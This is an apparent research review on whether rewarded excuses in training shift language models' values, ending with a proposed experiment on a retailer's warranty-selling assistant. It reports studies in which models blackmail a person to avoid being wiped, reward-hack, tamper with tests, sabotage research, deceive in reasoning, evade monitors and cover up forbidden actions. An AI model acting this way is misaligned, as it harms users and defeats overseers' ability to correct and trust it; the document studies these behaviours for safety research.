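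In a separate run, Khursheed and colleagues replaced the maths wording with a paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders and to dislike partial answers. The trained model gave harmful answers to 96 percent of requests with this paragraph and under 1 percent without it. In 94 percent of the harmful answers, the model cited the grader's wishes in its reasoning. This reasoning is closer to a frank admission that it was acting for the reward than to an excuse about small weapons. But this run started from the original model without the rules, and they report no comparison of how far the two kinds of reasoning spread the misconduct. No published study appears to have trained copies of one model on the same misconduct, some with self-written excuses and others with frank admissions.

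## Do reasons that developers teach on purpose carry over to new moral cases?

In a similar comparison on good conduct, Anthropic trained copies of a model on refusals that contained more or less ethical reasoning. If good reasons in training text can change what a model does in very different cases, bad reasons might too, because the training algorithm doesn't check whether an argument is sound.

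### Refusals with and without reasons

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes chose seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles an organization's email learns that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training out this behaviour. They attribute the behaviour mainly to a gap in the earlier safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats. In their account, a model that had to act by itself fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs.

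They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those it would be tested on, in which the assistant could have reached its goal by unethical means but didn't. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

Next, they generated new responses to the same kind of dilemma with an extra instruction in the system prompt. The most effective version described the model as opposing deception, open about its uncertainty and willing to leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only responses in which the assistant behaved well. These responses contained more explicit reasoning about ethics, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3 percent. The results were similar when every dataset contained 8,000 responses.

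This comparison nearly holds conduct fixed while varying only the reasons, but two published samples show that the conduct varied too. In the sample produced without the instruction, an assistant that assesses damage to ships refuses to sabotage a rival system, saying briefly that sabotage would compromise its integrity. With the instruction, an assistant in a different dilemma refuses to falsify performance data. It goes through its obligations one by one, then plans to document the problem, object to the flawed criteria and use the proper channels. A model trained on the second kind of response learns a legitimate way to object as well as a reason not to cheat. As in the hacking experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, the text may also contain traces of the removed prompt.

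### Advice, documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also wanted training material that looked nothing like the test. In one dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For example, a power grid's security architect asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval, because recent attacks have moved faster than staff could respond. The assistant declines to pick a number, asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only easily reversed measures.

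Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct to about 1 percent. The researchers needed about 85 million tokens to get the same result from dilemmas like those in the test, even with the fuller reasons. Claude had rewritten each response in the advice data using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct was 19 percent.

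Other models learned from documents instead of conversations. Some documents were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts about the constitution. Others were stories about AIs behaving well, which described the AIs' reasons and states of mind. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

The researchers checked some of the models with a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour.

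| Training material | Misconduct before | Misconduct after | Separate audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in dilemmas like the test | 22% | 15% | No improvement |
| Refusals in such dilemmas, with fuller ethical reasons | 22% | 3%, or 1% with more data | No improvement |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 22% | 1% | Best overall score |
| Constitution documents and stories | 65% | 19% | Improved when combined with good example chats |

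The last row covers only blackmail and comes from models that started with much less safety training, so its percentages aren't comparable with the others.

Fuller reasons in the refusals made a large difference on cases like the training cases, but in the audits, training on such cases didn't improve behaviour elsewhere. The advice and the documents did improve it, but they differed from the refusals in subject, format and conduct as well as in their reasons. None of these experiments shows that reasons alone, with conduct held fixed, change what a model does in distant cases.

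Some evidence suggests that the models' moral judgment changed along with their behaviour. In a sample from before the advice training, a model calls blackmailing Kyle an "ethical gray area" and goes ahead because its instructions are to serve American interests. In a sample from after the training, a model considers five options, including blackmail, and accepts being wiped, reasoning that having this goal "doesn't justify any means to achieve it". Practice in judging other people's dilemmas changed how the model acted in its own. The retailer's assistant would have to show the reverse effect, with its own sales changing how it judges a doctor. The samples also don't show how common the change is.

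A model can also learn which principles Claude holds without fully adopting them. After training on the documents, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". This gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished commercial model. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. But models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they hadn't just memorized the text.

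The improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, though that training rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack if its training encouraged hacking. If they're right, teaching the retailer's assistant good reasons beforehand might not protect it from the effects of being rewarded for every sale.

### Rewarding good traits

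The advice experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning, which is closer to the warranty example. They wrote conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve fields. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a VIP tour in 50 minutes, which would require installing new firmware while most of the robots are working. Training rewards the model for choosing the least risky workable plan, including a way to reverse it and stating plainly what could still go wrong.

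These conversations made up 5 percent of the training, and the rest was standard. The new model did better than a model that had the same amount of standard training only on 44 of 53 tests built for other purposes. Across all 53, it scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

When the special 5 percent covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in its chain of thought rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Howe and Carroll asked whether 5 percent of bad responses would be enough to produce motivated reasoning. These results suggest that rewards in such a small share of training can affect behaviour on other subjects, at least when the rewards favour good conduct.

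Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore depended on what the reward favoured, not only on the conversations. More frequent refusals explain only part of it. The model rewarded for good traits refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2 percent, but it also scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when compared only on questions that both models answered.

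The researchers then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. The model's score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the special training. On questions about the model's goals and preferences, the declines were 0.07 and 0.46. Both models got much worse at answering health questions. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might provide some of the same protection.

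This study doesn't compare good answers that have different reasons behind them. Its results would make sense if the training had strengthened a generally careful and honest character, and Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may "entrench" a persona. The results are therefore better evidence that the model's character changed than that it adopted a principle.

### Learning from descriptions alone

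A model can also change its conduct after training on text that describes a behaviour without demonstrating it. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on one of two sets of artificial documents. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as never hacking and always trying to do what the user intends. Neither set contained examples of hacking.

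Many of the test tasks resemble the retailer's problem. In one, the model has to write a persuasive review of a phone, and a judge model labels the review a hack if it exaggerates the phone's features or plays down reported faults. In the largest model, hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after the documents about a hacking Claude and fell to 3.5 percent after the other documents. Haiku, a separate model, changed in the same way, but in two of the smaller models one set of documents didn't have the expected effect.

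The researchers also counted how often the models reasoned about maximizing their reward. In the largest model, this rose from 0.5 percent to 7.3 percent after the first set of documents and to 2.2 percent after the second, even though the second set reduced hacking. Some documents in the second set claimed that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, and the model apparently learned this idea along with the better conduct. This is some of the most specific evidence that a premise in training text can enter a model's reasoning, although the premise is about reward rather than right and wrong.

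Most of the effects shrank when the researchers gave Haiku more realistic post-training. The increase in deceptive behaviour disappeared in all but one version, and attempts to tamper with programming tests fell to about zero. Smaller effects on hacking and flattery sometimes remained, and these tended to be stronger after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. In another experiment, the models rarely sought reward after supervised fine-tuning. When they were then trained on tasks that encouraged hacking, those previously trained on text about a hacking Claude began reasoning about reward substantially more often than the others. What a model learns from text may therefore stay hidden until later training rewards it. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they used far more text about hacking than a model would normally encounter.

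### Where the lessons stayed narrow

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared the effects of good and bad reasons. The researchers started with a pre-trained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose a good action and another on 230,000 about AIs that choose a bad one. The documents, which included news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. A third copy was trained on neither set. The researchers then trained all three on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training that might hide the documents' effect.

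On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the copy that had read the good documents scored highest and the copy that had read the bad ones scored lowest, as expected. In more realistic chats, the two sets of documents had similar effects on all but two tests. The good documents led to less blackmail, but the bad ones led to better answers on a test of concern for human well-being. Both copies did at least as well as the one that had read neither set. On agentic tasks, the three copies didn't differ significantly on average.

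OpenAI suggests that exposure to any text about alignment might have helped more than the particular choices in the documents. Anthropic's documents may have worked better because they described one named assistant in detail, and the models also had some ordinary training in being harmless. Blackmail was the only chat test on which OpenAI found a clear advantage for the good documents, and Anthropic's main results for documents were also about blackmail. Success on that test may be weaker evidence of a model's wider values than it seems.

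Anthropic has used its methods on every commercial Claude model since Opus 4.5, but its own researchers still see limits. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is a general assessment, not a controlled comparison of training methods, but it comes from a team that investigates such incidents, and it covers later models than *Teaching Claude Why* does.

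### From good reasons to bad ones

Findings about training good conduct seem to apply to bad conduct too. Rewarding good answers about health improved OpenAI's models on other subjects, and rewarding wrong answers about health had already made o3-mini misbehave more widely. The documents about hacking also changed behaviour in both directions. It is much less certain that findings about the reasons developers teach apply to excuses, because those reasons fit together differently than excuses do.

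Kutasov and colleagues drew their reasons from a single constitution, applied them to many kinds of situation and had Claude revise every answer to fit. Nobody revises rewarded excuses this way, so they can contradict each other. If the retailer trains its assistant on many products, the assistant may sell the warranty on the grounds that adults can decide for themselves, then add insurance without asking on the grounds that customers don't know what is good for them. If someone then asks the assistant about a doctor who treats an adult against her will, the first excuse counts against the doctor and the second in his favour, so their effects could cancel out. The excuses agree only in supporting the sale, so a model trained on them would be more likely to learn to make excuses than to learn either principle.

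If the retailer sells only warranties, the excuse can be consistent. The amount of text isn't an obstacle, since the advice dataset was equivalent to only 3,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. But all the conversations would concern the same kind of sale, and when Anthropic trained a model on one kind of dilemma, its behaviour in other situations didn't improve. Rewarded excuses are therefore likely to lack either variety or consistency, whereas Anthropic's advice had both.

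Another difference is that most commercial models have already been trained to be honest and helpful, so good reasons strengthen tendencies they have, while an excuse for misconduct works against them. This should make excuses harder to learn, but perhaps not by much. The assistant's excuse relies on respect for people's choices, which a well-trained model probably already values, so training would only have to teach the model to apply that value where it doesn't belong. Such an excuse may be easier to learn than an openly selfish principle, such as that a sale matters more than the customer.

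## How could a change of values be told from a change of habit?

If warranty training did teach the retailer's assistant that adults should be free to make their own mistakes, the usual tests might not detect it. They might also seem to show a change of values when the assistant had only become less willing to refuse.

### Refusals, missed shifts and false alarms

One way to measure a model's values is to give it requests in which two values conflict and see which one its answers favour. The 2026 study *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* did this with 43,960 requests and 265 values, ranging from luxury to intellectual property rights. For some of these values, a refusal usually earns the highest score, so a model that often refuses scores high on all of them. The value rankings of many leading models followed their general tendency to refuse. The values favoured by refusals ranked high for Claude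 models and low for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers then rewrote the test to avoid refusals, but some of the link between the rankings and the tendency to refuse remained.

Rewarding an assistant for every sale could make it more compliant in general, which might look like greater respect for personal freedom on a test like this. A model has little reason to refuse a question about whether a doctor acted wrongly, but researchers would still need to count refusals separately.

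Studies of emergent misalignment often use eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues chose after seeing their results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20 percent on these questions, compared with 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Even these eight questions can miss a change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* scores eight kinds of misconduct separately and expresses each change as a share of the largest possible increase. If a model deceives in 60 percent of its answers before training and 72 percent afterwards, the change is (0.72 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.30. Averaged over eight open models, training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Training on one set of bad mathematics answers also gave a rate of 0.00 but raised deception by 0.31. The researchers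 trained each model only once on each dataset, so we don't know how much these figures vary between runs.

Standard scoring can also exaggerate a change. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a model trained on fiction answered a question about scuba diving with a rambling story, and the judge model marked the answer as misaligned. Another model, trained on customer service, gave dangerous advice about an electrical outlet, apparently out of ignorance. Similarly, if the retailer's assistant answered the doctor question by talking about product cover, that would show that the topic of its training had carried over, but not necessarily a moral view.

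### Reasoning can hide what training changed

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was harmful, and then asked each copy whether it would take more resources, access or influence than its task needed. The table shows how far each copy's rate of acceptable answers fell, in percentage points, below that of a copy trained only on correct advice.

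| Harmful share of training answers | Drop with reasoning on | Drop with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With its reasoning on, the copy trained on 75 percent harmful advice seemed unaffected. Even a short stretch of reasoning hid most of the change. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, the drop at 75 percent was 15 points, compared with 23 when nothing came before the answer, but that difference could be due to chance. Reasoning may hide the change because the training answers contained none, so training mainly changed how the model answers without it. The warranty responses do contain reasoning, so the pattern might differ, but researchers should still test the assistant with and without reasoning.

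Fine-tuning also made the model more likely to reach its 8,000-token limit before answering. The original almost never did this. The copy trained on correct advice ran out at least once on 30 percent of the questions, and the copy trained on harmful advice did so on 40 percent. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again. He later found signs that the longest deliberations showed more of the change, so discarding them may have hidden part of it.

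### Verdicts, acts and expectations

Asking models about themselves can also give misleading answers. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models rated themselves 77.5 percent altruistic on average but acted altruistically 65.6 percent of the time.

Part of this kind of gap between verdict and action can come from the test itself. Reblitz-Richardson paired each of his scenarios with a version without the pressure to misbehave. OLMo-3 still acted against its own verdict in 10 percent of these versions, about half as often as under pressure, so pressure accounted for only about half of the gap. The verdicts were also unstable. Rewording a scenario changed which option OLMo-3 judged right 30 percent of the time.

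Reblitz-Richardson also wrote scenarios in which following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present. Reasoning about the stakes still moved OLMo-3 toward following the rule. A doctor question that mentions hospital policy might therefore measure respect for rules instead of views about patients, so it should leave policy out. The rest of the question should be detailed, because *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* cites research in which people's answers to moral problems matched their behaviour less well when the problems gave less context.

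*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* adds a useful third question, about what people would actually do, to those about what is right and what the model itself would choose. After thousands of warranty sales, the assistant might expect doctors to leave out information more often without itself approving of the omissions.

### Looking for the excuse inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of rationalization in a model's activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) did this in *Catching rationalization in the act*, where they tested three small open models with planted hints. They labelled a response "motivated" if the hint had made the model switch to the hinted option, and "aligned" if the model chose that option with or without the hint. The two kinds of response can look alike because both argue for the hinted option and the researchers left out any that mentioned the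 hint.

They then trained a probe, a small predictor that uses the model's activations, to tell the two apart. The probe did better than GPT-5-nano, which was given the full text, when it used activations from the end of the reasoning, and about as well when it used activations from before the reasoning began. A harder task was to distinguish motivated responses in advance from all others, including those in which the model would resist the hint. Given one motivated response and one other, the probe ranked them correctly 65 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

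Probes might be most useful when a model argues well. Khursheed and colleagues found that monitors caught less of a model's cheating after it had been trained to follow a set of rules.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, showed that a model's inclination before it reasons can produce a rationalization. They studied whether models would use a software tool, and could usually predict the decision before any reasoning. They then pushed the models' activations toward the opposite decision. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11 and 79 percent of the decisions that followed reasoning, depending on the model and the test. Pushing in an unrelated direction reversed none. The reasoning often justified the new decision. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and its only tool was a volume control, it normally explained that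 it couldn't play music, but after the push it justified setting the volume to 100.

However, an answer that a probe can decode isn't necessarily one the model has decided on. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it mentioned a wrong option in its reasoning. They could identify the option it was about to mention 97 percent of the time, but its final answer only 22 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent by chance. In another experiment, with a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the option the model would mention next.

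For the warranty question, probes could help researchers detect a habit of justifying. They could ask moral questions with and without a hint favoring the lenient verdict, and check whether motivated responses had become more common on subjects unrelated to sales. They would need a similar model trained on harmless material for comparison. In Kaplan's study, training on correct advice alone shifted an internal measure of power-seeking, and this shift was about twice the additional shift from harmful content.

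A model might lean toward a verdict before it starts reasoning either out of habit or because it has thoroughly learned a principle, so an early lean wouldn't distinguish the two. A better test would be to find the direction in the activations that corresponds to the premise about adults, and weaken it while the model judges the doctor. If the extra leniency disappeared while verdicts on unrelated cases stayed the same, the premise was probably causing the leniency.

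### Seven versions of a sale

The missing experiment would keep the questionable sales the same and vary only the reasoning before them. Researchers would start with an open model that has had ordinary safety training and prepare several thousand training conversations with confused customers, in seven versions. Five versions would end with the same recommendations of a needless warranty, and the other two would end with a harmless sale.

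| Version | Reasoning | Sale |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | None | Needless warranty |
| Own excuse | The model's own argument that adults can decide for themselves | Needless warranty |
| Borrowed excuse | The same argument in an unrelated model's words | Needless warranty |
| Frank admission | The warranty is useless, but a sale earns the reward | Needless warranty |
| Neutral text | A description of the kettle, as long as the excuse | Needless warranty |
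| Excuse, harmless sale | The model's own argument that adults can decide for themselves | An orange kettle that the customer wants |
| Neutral text, harmless sale | A description of the kettle, as long as the excuse | An orange kettle that the customer wants |

The most important comparison is between the model's own excuse and neutral text. Leaving out the reasoning is a weaker control, because Kaplan's results suggest that a model trained without reasoning may change mainly in how it answers when it doesn't reason. The model being trained should also write the neutral text and the admissions. Otherwise, subliminal learning could make the excuse more influential because the model wrote it, regardless of what it argues. The borrowed excuse then tests whether it matters who wrote the argument.

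The harmless sales test whether the argument affects the model's judgments even when there is no misconduct to excuse. Suppose that after training on needless sales, the model excuses the doctor 25 percent of the time if the training text included the argument, and 20 percent if it included neutral text instead. If the figures for harmless sales are 24 and 20 percent, the argument adds 5 points when it excuses misconduct and 4 points when it doesn't. Most of the effect would then come from training on the argument itself rather than from its use as an excuse.

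Researchers can train on all seven versions directly with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is harder to control because the model writes its own responses. One solution is to reward a response only if it makes the assigned sale and a judge model confirms that it contains the assigned kind of reasoning. Brief fine-tuning beforehand would make each kind of reasoning common enough to earn rewards. The researchers would then compare models that make their assigned sale equally often. For the borrowed excuse, they would insert the other model's text, let the model being trained write the recommendation, and reinforce both.

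Unlike most real training, this reward scores the reasoning as well as the sale. Another run should therefore reward only the sale and record which excuses the model produces on its own.

### Questions that separate the four lessons

Khursheed and colleagues varied the reasons given for a fixed set of rules. They gave some models no reason, told others that their constitution assigned the rules, and told a third group that the rules served American interests. When asked to explain a preference for an American company, models in the last two groups gave the reasons they had learned. Yet after reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules, the three groups did about equally well on standard tests of misalignment and honesty. These tests did not include cases where the different reasons would lead to different conclusions.

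The warranty experiment needs cases of that kind. The table extends the earlier predictions about the doctor and the dog to more cases, and shows which versions of the training should produce each pattern. Changes are relative to the untrained model.

| Test question | Local habit | Habit of justifying | Adopted principle | Changed character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic: may the assistant recommend the needless warranty? | More lenient | More lenient | More lenient | More lenient |
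| Same premise, new topic: was it wrong for a doctor not to tell an adult patient about a side effect? | No change | Depends on the slant of the question | More lenient | More lenient |
| The same question about a small child | No change | Depends on the slant | No change | More lenient |
| New topic, no shared premise: was it wrong for boys to tease a stray dog? | No change | Depends on the slant | No change | More lenient |
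| Another person's conduct: was it wrong for a seller at another shop to push the warranty? | Little or no change | Depends on the slant | More lenient | More lenient |
| Versions that should show the pattern | Own and borrowed excuse | Own and borrowed excuse | Own and borrowed excuse, perhaps also the excuse with a harmless sale | All five with needless sales, though perhaps not equally |

To measure the effect of slant, researchers would ask each question twice, once mentioning a colleague who approved of the act and once mentioning one who objected. A habit of justifying should widen the gap between the two verdicts on every subject. The questions about the doctor and the boys concern other people's conduct, so they should have counterparts about the assistant's own, such as whether it would leave out the side effect if it worked for a clinic.

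The untrained model must also excuse each act often enough for researchers to detect a change. Suppose training multiplies the odds of a lenient verdict by 4/3 on every subject, as a change of character might. If the model excused the doctor 20 percent of the time before training, it would now do so 25 percent of the time. But if it excused the boys only 1 percent of the time, the new rate would be about 1.3 percent. Researchers would probably miss that increase and wrongly conclude that the model had adopted a principle about adults. This is why the boys in the table only tease the dog. Researchers should adjust the details of each case until the untrained model excuses the act about 20 percent of the time.

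Researchers should ask each question in several wordings, with reasoning on and off, and give the model enough tokens to finish. Some tests should use prompts that resemble the training, since misalignment can stay hidden without them. If the verdicts are multiple-choice, researchers should shuffle the letters, as *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) does, so that a preference for "A" can't pass for a moral judgment in a probe's results.

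### How many answers, and how many models?

Suppose the researchers want to distinguish a 20 percent rate of lenient verdicts from a 25 percent rate. They accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090 answers

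The formula assumes that answers are independent, but answers to different wordings of the same question tend to agree. In Kaplan's data, this agreement made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large. In the worst case, the researchers would need about 3,270 answers, for example from 545 questions with six wordings each.

More data is needed to show that leniency rises for the adult patient but not for the child, because this requires comparing two differences, each with its own error. If the rate for the child stays at 20 percent, the same calculation gives a required sample of about 2,090 independent answers to each of the two questions for each version.

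More answers from one trained model can't show how much the results depend on chance events in training, such as the order of the examples. Suppose these events alone make the rate of lenient verdicts vary between models with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 1,090 independent answers from each model, the researchers would need to train about eight models on each version to detect a 5-point difference. Even with unlimited answers, they would need about seven.

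The full experiment would need 112 models, eight for each combination of the seven versions and two kinds of training. A smaller first stage could use 32 models, with only supervised fine-tuning and four versions. In these versions, either the model's own excuse or neutral text would come before either a needless or a harmless sale.

### What would count against the hypothesis?

The clearest evidence against a change of values would be if models trained on their own excuses judged the adult patient's doctor no more leniently than models trained on neutral text did. But failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small experiment could miss one. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 percent confidence interval. If that range were 2 points in either direction, the researchers could rule out a 5-point effect.

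Researchers would also have to show that the experiment could have detected a change of values. The trained models should repeat the excuse in new warranty conversations, or they haven't learned it. Another model, trained on essays arguing directly that adults should be free to make their own mistakes, should become more lenient toward the doctor. If it doesn't, the test may be unable to detect an adopted principle.

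Some increases in leniency would also count against the hypothesis. If neutral text or a frank admission in place of the excuse produced the same increase, the cause would be the sales rather than the excuse. An equal increase for the adult and the child would be evidence that the models hadn't adopted a principle. If the excuse made models more lenient after supervised fine-tuning but not after reinforcement learning, that would mean models can learn a moral premise from text, but there would be much less reason to worry about rewarding excuses they write themselves.
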